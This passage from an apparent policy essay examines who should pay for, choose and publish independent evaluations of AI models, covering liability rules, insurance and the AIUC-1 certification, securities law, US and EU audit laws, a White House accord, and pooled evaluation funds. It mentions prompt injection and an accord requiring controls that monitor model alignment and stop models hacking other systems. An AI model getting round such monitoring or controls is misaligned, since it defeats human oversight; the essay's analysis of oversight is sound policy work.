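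Lawsuits also eventually make companies disclose their secrets. Litigation in the 1990s forced American tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, including decades of research on smoking. The EU directive gives claimants access to a developer's evidence, but lets courts protect trade secrets by closing hearings or redacting documents. Even when the evidence becomes public, it comes after the harm, too late for people deciding whether to use the model.

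Aviation has a better solution. The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes its reports on plane crashes, but federal law bars the board's conclusions from lawsuits for damages. Victims can still use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI could keep a published evaluation out of court while leaving the developer's logs available to claimants. Victims would lose some persuasive evidence and have to pay experts to reach the same conclusions again. That seems reasonable if otherwise nobody outside the developer would read the report.

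### Connecticut's benefit for verified companies

Connecticut has tried to make outside checks useful to developers in court. HB 5222, passed in May 2026, lets the state choose up to five independent verification organisations for a pilot programme, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. These private bodies assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. If someone sues a verified company, the verification can count as evidence in its favour. This is weaker than immunity, because the victim can still bring the case.

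Such a benefit could persuade a developer to buy an evaluation when liability alone would not. In the $10 billion example, a developer that expects to bear 10% of the harm wouldn't buy the evaluation, because it costs $5 million and cuts the developer's expected liability by only $4 million, from $10 million to $6 million. If verification also halved the developer's share of the remaining harm, its expected liability would fall to $3 million. The developer would then buy the evaluation, since it would save $7 million.

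A worthless check could also halve the developer's share of the liability. If a lenient verifier charged $2 million and found nothing, the developer's liability would fall to $5 million, leaving it $3 million ahead, compared with only $2 million after the real evaluation. Connecticut controls which organisations can take part, which should keep out the worst verifiers, but to catch lenient ones it would also have to repeat some of their work, as the independent staff did in Gujarat. Unless a state makes publication a condition, a company can show a judge its certificate without publishing the report behind it.

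### Should evaluators be immune?

Evaluators also worry about lawsuits, because testing a model without permission may break the developer's terms of service or even an anti-hacking law. In "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. This promise would directly support public evaluation, since it would mainly help people who test released models and publish their findings.

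Protecting an evaluator from lawsuits by the victims of its own mistakes is much harder to justify. If a firm charges $5 million to test a model and approves it after missing an obvious flaw, the people the model later harms may want to sue the firm. But a firm would be foolish to accept the job if it risked a $10 billion claim for a $5 million fee. New York's highest court faced a similar problem in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which a lender had relied on accounts that auditors carelessly approved. The court refused to hold the auditors liable for negligence to everyone who might read their work, but did not protect them from claims of fraud.

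Complete immunity would remove one of the few penalties for a lenient report. It could also excuse careless testing, which can harm outsiders directly, as the break-ins from Irregular's test environment showed.

Brundage and colleagues recommend narrower protection for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith, provided that auditors follow established best practice. They want to avoid a liability gap, in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for a harm. A legislature could close most of that gap by protecting evaluators only from claims of ordinary negligence and leaving the developer's liability unchanged. It could also limit the protection to evaluators that publish their results, which would give them a reason to insist on publication in contract negotiations.

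## How buyers, insurers and investors could demand evaluations

Customers, insurers and investors can refuse to make a deal with a developer unless it provides evidence of safety. They can do this before anything goes wrong and without going to court, whereas a lawsuit makes the developer pay afterward. The developer will probably pay for the evidence if it needs the deal more than the other side does.

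### From questionnaire to contract

Companies have good reason to check AI systems before buying them. If a bank's chatbot gives a customer disastrous advice, the customer will probably sue the bank, not the model's developer. Dave Garland, whose firm invests on behalf of the National Association of Realtors, complains in Fathom's *The Missing Layer* that older industries have to accept "100% of the liability" for systems they can't fully audit.

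A large company usually starts vetting a supplier with a questionnaire about security, testing and data handling. Its lawyers and security staff then ask for proof. A startup selling an AI customer service agent to a large company faces custom evaluations, red-teaming by outsiders, legal reviews and a security sign-off, according to a profile of an AI insurance company in the newsletter Why You Should Join. The profile is promotional, but its list of checks is plausible.

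Finally, the contract can make the supplier's answers binding. It can require the supplier to reach a certain score, warn the buyer before changing the model, let the buyer run tests, or compensate the buyer for losses. Garland asks suppliers who say their system is safe whether they are willing to take on the risk. A supplier that agrees has a reason to test properly even if the buyer never reads a report.

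A contract can also forbid testing. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a leading law school that nearly licensed an AI product under a contract barring any "test or review" of it. The supplier removed the clause after last-minute negotiations, so it may have been boilerplate that few customers had challenged.

US federal agencies shouldn't be able to sign such a clause for AI that affects people's rights. In 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets the rules for agencies, told them to write contracts that required suppliers to test AI before and during its use, including by red-teaming, and give the agency the results. The Trump administration replaced these rules in 2025. According to Ho and colleagues, the new rules still call for realistic testing before an agency uses AI for high-impact purposes, but they also call for government staff to take a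 more active part in monitoring how well it works. Taxpayers may therefore pay for some testing that suppliers would have paid for under the earlier rules.

In the customer service example, the startup pays for the red-teaming because it wants the sale, and the frontier developer probably pays nothing. The startup can give the buyer the system card for the model it uses, but it is too small a customer to demand a new evaluation from the developer. Garland says such suppliers often cite the model's reputation as proof that their own product works, but a product built on a reliable model can still be unsafe.

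A bank that buys directly from the developer has more influence. If enough big customers asked for the same evaluation, the developer could buy it once and send them all the report. This is the most likely way for buyers to shift the cost to the developer. But they would mostly ask about their own problems. In a survey of 820 decision-makers in the first half of 2026, 55% named reliability and made-up answers as their top challenge in adopting generative AI, and 53% pointed to privacy and security, according to Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*.

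### Why buyers use the developer's own tools

Many of these questions never reach an outside evaluator, because developers sell evaluation tools along with their models. OpenAI and Google both offer software that lets customers test a model on their own examples. Sacra's *Procurement Barriers Favor In-Provider Evals* argues that buyers choose these tools because they are easier to approve, even if an outsider's test is better. A hospital that already has a contract and a security review for the model can switch on another feature, while an outside evaluator would need a new contract and access to patients' records. Sacra offers no figures on how many buyers make this choice, but the argument is plausible.

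The customer chooses the questions, so the developer can't easily rig the result. But the customer pays the developer for the computing, and the results stay in the customer's account.

Buyers who want an outside evaluator have trouble choosing one. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". The field has no reliable accreditation, so large companies tend to turn to one of a few well-known evaluators. This helps established evaluators, but buyers have little reason to pay extra for a more careful test because they can't see the difference.

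### How an insurer creates demand for tests

An insurer has a better reason than most payers to want an accurate test, because it loses money if it insures something dangerous too cheaply. Suppose that half of the companies selling AI agents are careful and cause average claims of $20,000 a year, while the other half are careless and cause $100,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone $60,000. Then someone develops a $15,000 test that careful companies pass and careless ones fail. (These numbers are invented and leave out the insurer's own costs.)

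| Yearly cost to the company | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the test | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Careful companies take it | $35,000, including the test | $100,000 |

The careful company saves $25,000. The insurer can now assume that any company without a certificate is careless and charge it the full $100,000, which creates demand for the test without the insurer having to pay for it. A careless company could reduce its cost to $35,000 by becoming careful and passing the test, so it would save money if the improvements cost less than $65,000 a year.

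An insurer would also have a reason to keep the test strict. If half of the careless companies passed, claims from certified companies would average about $46,700, and an insurer that charged them $20,000 would lose heavily. A developer that chooses its own evaluator has no similar reason to object to a lenient one.

Insurers can also exclude AI from their ordinary policies. This creates demand for testing only if companies need AI cover badly enough to undergo testing to get it elsewhere. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the example of tankers carrying Iranian oil, which could not unload without insurance. But most companies can use AI without insuring it, and if their policy excludes AI, many will carry the risk themselves rather than pay for testing.

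### How manufacturers came to pay Underwriters Laboratories

The strongest precedent for this route is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on many American electrical goods. The 1893 World's Fair in Chicago was full of new electrical equipment, which worried fire insurers. William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector, checked the site. In its own history, UL (2019) credits his inspections with helping persuade insurers to cover the fair.

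Fire insurers and some manufacturers then backed a laboratory, which Merrill opened above a fire patrol station with $350 of equipment, according to UL's *129 Years*. His first report, in March 1894, was on a type of asbestos paper that was fireproof, as claimed, but absorbent. The next year his team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test.

Insurers subsidised product testing by Underwriters Laboratories (UL) for about two decades. In 1906 UL introduced a label for products that met its standards, and its inspectors visited factories to check that later batches met them too. In 1917 it became financially independent of the insurers' association and began to fund itself with fees from manufacturers, who paid whether or not their products passed. About half of the products failed, but demand for labels still grew, from 50 million a year in 1915 to 50 million a month in 1923.

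This was a developer-pays model, but manufacturers had less power over UL than AI developers have over their evaluators. Insurers used the UL label to judge risk, so a manufacturer couldn't switch to a more lenient laboratory that insurers didn't trust. UL also inspected thousands of factories, so it didn't depend on the business of any one of them. Councils of outside experts, many of them insurers, had to approve its findings. The National Fire Protection Association also wrote UL's results into its safety codes, so insurers weren't the only source of demand.

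UL mostly tested for the risks that worried insurers. Its work helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools, because asbestos doesn't burn. Asbestos later proved deadly to people who inhaled it, a danger that a fire insurer had no reason to investigate. UL also gave shoppers only a label, while it sent favourable results to insurers and the complete report to the manufacturer.

### AI exclusions and AIUC-1

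AI insurance is at a much earlier stage. Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so insurers often covered losses from it without having charged for them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with the early 2000s, when insurers discovered that ordinary policies were covering losses from hacking, so they excluded those losses and sold separate cyber insurance.

AI exclusions are spreading in insurance policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced an optional clause that excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI from general liability cover. The clause defines generative AI broadly enough to include a system that writes text or code. Most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI in September, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes,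 2026). In October the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that broad exclusions could create confusion (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Insurers are cautious partly because AI can repeat a mistake thousands of times. Lyons gives the example of a faulty vision system that approves an entire production run of defective goods. A flaw in a frontier model could be worse for an insurer because many customers might use the same model and be affected at once, which rarely happens with fires in different cities.

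Several insurers sell AI cover. AgentInsured's *AI Liability Insurance Market Map 2026* (2026), an unsigned guide, lists HSB for small businesses, Testudo and Counterpart for medium-sized ones, and Armilla and Munich Re for large ones. But few companies seem to be buying it. Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell insurers evidence about AI risks, says in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that most companies have no AI-specific policy and many have lost cover they used to have.

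The closest thing to UL's label is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Fortune, 2025). To get certified, a company has its agent tested for problems such as made-up answers and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The company can then use the results to apply for insurance. The audit firm LRQA, which has joined the scheme, says more than 100 people responsible for risk at large companies gave feedback on the standard.

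Most evidence of uptake comes from certified companies. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, said that certification had allowed "leading insurers" to offer it AI-specific cover for the first time, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Certification has therefore helped a company get insurance, as intended, in at least one case, but this doesn't show that certified agents cause fewer losses, which will take years of claims data to establish.

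AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Critics see a conflict of interest at every step, while AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused harm. That reply has merit, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear. If other insurers cover most of it, AIUC still gains from every certificate but loses much less when a certified agent causes harm.

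The companies that pay for these certificates mostly build agents, often on another company's model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could extend demand to frontier developers by offering better terms to businesses that use an audited model. If 10,000 businesses each saved $2,000 a year this way, together they would have a $20 million annual incentive to choose that model, and its developer could afford a serious audit. Two of the paper's authors work for AIUC and one for UL Solutions, a testing company that grew out of UL, so these three know the business and stand to gain from it. Even so, Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for the everyday risks of using AI than for the highly uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

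### What banks must check before a share sale

In finance, an underwriter is a bank that helps a company sell its shares. American law gives these banks a strong reason to investigate the company. Before a public sale, the company files a registration statement describing its business and risks. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the statement contains an important falsehood or misleading omission. The company can be liable even if it was careful, but an underwriter can use the "due diligence" defence if it shows that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement.

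CertFuel's *Due Diligence on Issuers*, a guide for people taking finance exams, explains that a completed checklist or assurances from a company's managers don't automatically give underwriters a due diligence defence. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), underwriters lost that defence after largely accepting what a builder of bowling alleys had told them. But underwriters don't have to carry out every possible check, because the court asks only whether their belief in the company's statements was reasonable, according to Business Law Today.

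Suppose a developer's statement says that it tests every model for dangerous hacking abilities before release. A careful bank would ask for the test records, interview the staff and perhaps hire an expert to judge the methods. But if the statement warns that the models might cause a catastrophe and that the tests might miss it, the bank has much less to check, because the warning is true. Section 11 applies to misleading statements, not dangerous products, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by adding warnings instead of evaluations.

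Anthropic recently went through this process. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and the sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The risk section of its filing ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who went through the filing, still thought it played down the danger (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). There is no public sign that the banks commissioned a safety evaluation, but they may have commissioned one privately, since they have no duty to publish what they check.

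A bank could rely more heavily on an evaluator that agreed to certify part of the filing, as accountants certify the accounts. The bank would then only need to have no good reason to doubt that part. But investors could sue the evaluator if it was wrong. Accountants can defend themselves by showing that they followed the accepted practices of their profession, according to Morgan Lewis' *Ninth Circuit Confirms Securities Act of 1933 Does Not Impose Strict Liability* (2025). AI evaluators have few accepted practices to cite, so a sensible one would charge a great deal or refuse to certify.

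The law also measures harm by the share price. Investors can't recover losses above the original offering price, according to Paul, Weiss' *District Court Holds That Negative Causation Defense Bars Section 11 Liability*. If Anthropic's shares rose to $120 and then fell to $90 on news of a hidden safety problem, nobody could recover that loss under Section 11. If they fell to $60, investors could claim up to $23 a share, the difference from the offering price, or about $22.5 billion for the 980 million shares in the offering. Any bank would take a liability that large seriously, but people harmed by the model would receive none of the money.

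Investors can ask for more than the law requires. Several nonprofits warned investors about the developer xAI's poor safety record before its owner, SpaceX, sold shares in June 2026, according to Askhoma's *Former OpenAI Staffers Warn*. SpaceX still raised $75 billion. One of the nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards, relies on private donors, so philanthropy paid for some of the checking.

### Outsiders, duplicate tests and confidential reports

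A bank wants to know whether a chatbot answers mortgage questions accurately, not whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon. Liability insurers care more about harm to outsiders because they pay victims' claims, but they pay only claims that victims can win, and only up to the policy's limit. Investors care when harm to outsiders threatens the share price. Some developers also have few customers to satisfy, and Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, which has not prioritized releasing products.

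Buyers also find it hard to share the cost of evaluations. If 100 banks used the same model and a $500,000 evaluation were worth $50,000 to each, no bank would buy it alone, even though it would be worth $5 million to them together. If it were worth $600,000 to each bank and they all kept their reports secret, they might buy the same evaluation 100 times, for $50 million. If one bank published its report, the other 99 could use it for free, so each bank would have a reason to wait for another to buy the evaluation.

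Shared certification solves this problem well. The developer pays $500,000 once, shows every bank the certificate, and recovers the cost by charging each bank $5,000 more. The banks would still need to test their own use of the model because, for example, a system suitable for adults may be unsuitable for children. Girish Nadkarni, the chief AI officer of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, told Fathom that hiring outside auditors for every use would be unworkable, but that it becomes almost standard for high-risk decisions. A certificate would also need regular renewal, because a developer can change a model overnight.

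Certification does less to protect third parties. The body that writes the standard could add a test of whether a model helps people make weapons, but the test would raise the price of the certificate without attracting many customers. Developers would resist it unless large buyers or insurers insisted, and they have little reason to insist.

Secrecy is easier to reduce. Suppliers usually show evaluation reports to customers only under a confidentiality agreement, but along with the certificate, a certifier could publish the standard it used, the version of the model it tested, a summary of the results and the share of applicants that fail. This would cost little and reveal few secrets. But buyers and insurers can already see the full report, so someone else would have to ask for the public version.

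## Laws, pledges and pooled funds that make developers pay

A legislature can require developers to undergo an outside evaluation even if no buyer or insurer wants one. It can also decide who picks the evaluator and who can read the report. So far, American lawmakers have said much more about who should be evaluated than about who should choose the evaluator, pay for the evaluation or publish the report.

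### Licensed evaluators and compulsory audits

Many of the new laws rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed private bodies of experts that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Unlike other AI evaluators, an IVO has to convince a licensing authority that it is competent and independent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Uma Kalkar and colleagues, includes an overview of the American laws and bills as of October 2026.

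Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit for catastrophic risks every year from 2028. Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" from frontier companies, but Kalkar and colleagues found no authority responsible for deciding who qualifies. A strict reading of "financially independent" would exclude any auditor that relies on developers' fees. A looser reading would allow fees as long as the auditor didn't own shares in developers or depend on one client, and most of the firms that now sell evaluations could qualify. Since nobody is responsible for assigning auditors, developers will presumably choose and pay their own.

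California's two laws don't require anyone to buy an evaluation. SB 813 lets a state agency designate organisations as IVOs if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes this as an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can hack a company network doesn't seem to count unless another law requires it.

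According to Xinhua, OpenAI supported both laws and urged Congress to make safety requirements mandatory nationally. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that California's audit rules would clash with national and international standards still in development.

Connecticut's pilot, which gives verified companies some help in court, is also voluntary. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence for IVOs. The state could revoke the licence if an IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Virginia has only ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

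Two federal proposals would require evaluations twice a year. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026, would make the largest frontier developers have independent verification organizations (IVOs) assess them. These IVOs would be licensed through the Department of Commerce. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would have CAISI, the US government's AI testing institute, license the IVOs. It would also override some state AI laws. OpenAI published its own plan in June, the same week as the discussion draft. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan as a "reverse federalism" that would turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones.

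Neither proposal is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the next one would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. President Trump also opposes federal AI legislation, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused.

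Signatories to the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe. A developer is also exempt if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

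The developer appoints the evaluator, and the code doesn't set up a fund to pay for the work. But the code does more to get findings published than the American laws appear to. The developer's report to the EU's AI Office must include or link to any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. That helps nonprofits and universities most, because they can do the work without buying access or finding a client.

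In the table, "none listed" means Kalkar and colleagues' overview mentions no publication rule. The full text of a law may still contain one.

| Law, bill or code | Status | Who must undergo an evaluation | Who chooses and pays the evaluator | What the public must see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers, yearly | Presumably the developer | None listed |
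| California SB 813 | Law | Nobody | Whoever wants an evaluation | None listed |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with a register by 2029 | Nobody, unless another state law requires an audit | Presumably the audited company | None listed |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, with a pilot programme | Nobody | Presumably the company, from up to five approved IVOs | None listed |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | Presumably the developer, from licensed IVOs | None listed |
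| Great American AI Act | Federal draft | Developers of frontier models, twice a year | Presumably the developer, from licensed IVOs | None listed |
| EU code of practice | In effect for companies that sign | Signatories with the most capable models, with exceptions | The developer | A summary of the developer's report, where needed to manage the risk |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies agreed to establish:

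1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

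The accord is voluntary, and although Trump called it "morally binding", no government body can enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it leaves open the possibility of later laws and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Trump seemed doubtful about the third layer. Duball quotes him as saying it was "very hard" to have somebody come in and get into such complex models.

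The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then.

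Anthropic had already brought in Accenture, so it had probably met the deadline for hiring an auditor before the deadline was set. The other companies can easily keep the promise because it leaves so much open. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also haven't fully defined the "key areas" that their new controls must monitor, according to 凤凰网科技. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs Schellman, the audit firm that certified Anthropic, so stricter qualifications would probably help her business. But she is right that two developers could fulfil the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

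The accord does not specify who pays for the audits, though "hire" suggests that each company will pay its own auditor. It lists the board committee as a reader of the auditor's report but does not appear to require a public version. A company could therefore hire a firm on 31 December, give it a narrow task with no end date, show the results only to its directors and still meet its commitment.

The third layer also serves a different purpose from most of the evaluations that METR and the British institute publish. An audit of controls checks whether a company's monitoring works as intended, while a dangerous-capability test measures what the model can do, which someone has to know before deciding what to monitor. If developers' money goes mainly to audits of controls, large audit and consulting firms could win most of it while donors and taxpayers keep paying to discover new dangers.

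### How a pooled fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory pooled fund so that companies pay for evaluations but can't choose their evaluators. They also suggest rules for most of what the accord leaves open.

A law would require developers to pay an evaluation fee into a fund in advance. Each developer's fee would depend on the expected evaluation work, based on factors such as how many model families it has, how much it changes them and how complicated they are to assess. If the fund needed $100 million a year and one developer accounted for 30% of the expected work, that developer would owe $30 million whatever the evaluators found. The fund could take legal action if the developer didn't pay.

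An independent administrator would collect the money, and neither developers nor evaluators could help govern it. A publicly accountable body would approve the administrator's budget and fees, and the administrator would publish an independent audit of its accounts every year. Most of the money would presumably pay for evaluations, but some would go into a reserve for repeating tests, investigating incidents and checking fixes. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto that work. Other accounts would pay for public reporting, administration, and grants for new methods and new evaluators.

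The administrator would choose an evaluator by inviting IVOs to bid for each job. Each bid would be a plan stating the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence needed. A committee would reject bids from organisations without the right skills or security, then compare the costs of the rest. If several qualified, it could rotate the work among them. The developer could object that an evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but couldn't ask for a particular one.

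The fund would pay evaluators in stages, for example when they had collected their data and when they delivered the report. They would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Not paying per failure is sensible, since a bonus for each one would encourage evaluators to report trivial failures.

The administrator would not see the findings, so that they couldn't influence its choice of evaluators. But it could pay an evaluator only if the evaluator had followed its plan, which is hard to judge without seeing the work. The administrator would probably have to rely on the judgment of the licensing body, which would receive the full report.

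The developer would also receive the full report, and regulators and courts could see it when they needed to act. The public would get a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limits, and anonymous findings combined from many evaluations. This is much better than a certificate, but Kalkar and colleagues don't list the method among the statement's required sections, so outsiders might not have enough information to judge the result. A pooled fund could therefore take the choice of evaluator away from the developer and still produce few public evaluations in the full sense. The law could fix this by requiring evaluators to publish their methods and detailed findings, with limited redactions.

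If a developer refused to hand over evidence, an arbitration authority would make a final, binding decision. If it disputed a finding, a panel of other IVOs would review the work, and the reserve would pay for the review. An evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding information.

### What the precedents paid for

Kalkar and colleagues cite the fees that support America's audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after Enron collapsed. Listed companies must pay the board a fee, largely in proportion to their market value, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. This is a good precedent for the levy, but the fees pay for inspecting auditors, not for the audits, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

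Drug-approval fees work similarly. Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their applications. In the 2025 financial year, the fee for an application that included clinical data was about $4.3 million. Again, the fee covers the review of the evidence, and the company still runs or commissions the clinical trials, which cost far more.

Neither precedent shows that a central fund can choose and pay for the tests themselves. They support a less ambitious system in which developers buy evaluations and pay a levy for a public body to inspect them. This would be easier to set up but would leave evaluators dependent on their clients. The Gujarat trial is better evidence for central assignment, although it also included repeat measurements.

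The Health Effects Institute, another of Kalkar and colleagues' examples, is closer to what they want. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund it to study air pollution, while independent committees oversee the research. After industry groups attacked two studies linking fine particles to early deaths, the institute had outside scientists reanalyse the data. In 2000 it published their results, which largely confirmed the link and so strengthened the case for regulating the companies that had helped pay for the work. Having to please a regulator as well as the industry probably helped the institute act independently of the industry.

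### Voluntary pools

Two other proposals would keep the pooled fund but make joining voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Developers that opted in would pay a fee. Tech Policy Press published a plan for frontier companies to set up a fund through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and have an independent nonprofit run it.

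| | Kalkar and colleagues | Federation of American Scientists | Tech Policy Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Companies that the law covers | Developers that opt in | Frontier companies that agree, perhaps with donors |
| How much | A fee based on the expected work | An industry fee | For example, 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI |
| Who chooses the evaluator | A committee under the fund's administrator | The clearinghouse | The fund |

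Under the 0.05% levy, a company with capital spending of $19 billion would pay about $10 million a year, and one spending $100 billion would pay $50 million. Just two companies at the top of that range would contribute $100 million, about ten times Barnes' estimate of the Frontier Model Forum's existing fund. But capital spending is a poor measure of a developer's size, because a company that rents its computing power may spend much less on data centres than one that builds them. A levy on all spending on computing would be fairer.

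A voluntary pool also attracts mainly careful developers, who have little to fear from an evaluator they didn't choose, because careless ones can stay out and hire their own. Members can also leave. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The trust, not Meta, holds the contracts with board members, which gives them some protection, but the board still relies on Meta to add more money.

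A pledge can be voluntary to sign but binding afterwards. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, clothing brands signed a safety agreement under which they helped fund factory inspections and accepted legally binding arbitration. In 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle a case that unions had brought under the agreement. AI developers could turn the White House accord into a similar contract without waiting for Congress, but they would have to give somebody the right to enforce it.

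### Who might capture the fund

A pooled fund gives one body control over much of an evaluator's income. An evaluator that annoys the fund's administrator might lose the whole market, whereas one hired directly by developers can look for another client if it annoys one of them. Published rules, rotation and other sources of money would help.

Developers can influence the governing body without having seats on it. Congress has to renew the drug-approval fees every five years, after the FDA negotiates its performance goals, including review deadlines, with the industry that pays the fees. "Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems" (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later, though FDA researchers disputed the data. AI developers would have a similar interest in fast evaluations, and an administrator worried about the next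 fee renewal might give evaluators too little time.

Politicians could capture the fund too. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the provision didn't survive in the Senate. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies more vulnerable to partisan influence. That risk supports having private auditors do the testing, but it also weakens the federation's own plan, in which a federal clearinghouse would choose those auditors. A nonprofit administrator whose governors serve fixed terms would be safer if a law guaranteed its income.

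### The cost to small developers

Desai worries that assessments could become too expensive for smaller companies. A flat fee would be too expensive for them. A fee of $5 million, for example, would equal 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 25% for a startup with $20 million.

The Illinois law and the FRONTIER AI Act avoid most of this problem because they apply only to large developers. An AI law could also copy the drug-approval system's fee waiver for some small companies' first applications. Kalkar and colleagues instead suggest a sliding scale, which they would need because they eventually want companies that only use AI to contribute too, and many of those are small.

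### Too few evaluators

A law can create demand for evaluators faster than anyone can train them. Kalkar and colleagues say that few people are qualified, and that many of them work for developers or for the evaluators that developers hire. Nobody yet certifies individual evaluators, and no body exists to accredit certifiers.

How serious this is depends on what the law requires. Suppose six developers each need an assessment every six months, and each assessment takes ten people three months (these staffing figures are invented). The 12 assessments a year would take 30 people working full time, which the existing organisations could probably manage with some hiring. But leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, and Kalkar and colleagues think a finding should apply only to the version tested. Assessing every release would take 90 people, and checking how thousands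 of schools, hospitals and employers use those models would take far more.

Twice-yearly audits would be manageable, but they could miss a model that a developer released and replaced between them. Continuous access, like METR's at Anthropic, would help the evaluator notice such a model. The law could also require an extra assessment when a developer's early tests show a large jump in ability.

More staff won't help if nobody knows how to measure the risk. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. A compulsory audit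 could then become a checklist that every company passes. Kalkar and colleagues propose phasing in requirements as methods improve and making evaluators disclose when no reliable method exists. Both ideas are sensible, and disclosure would cost almost nothing.

### Is catastrophic risk too narrow?

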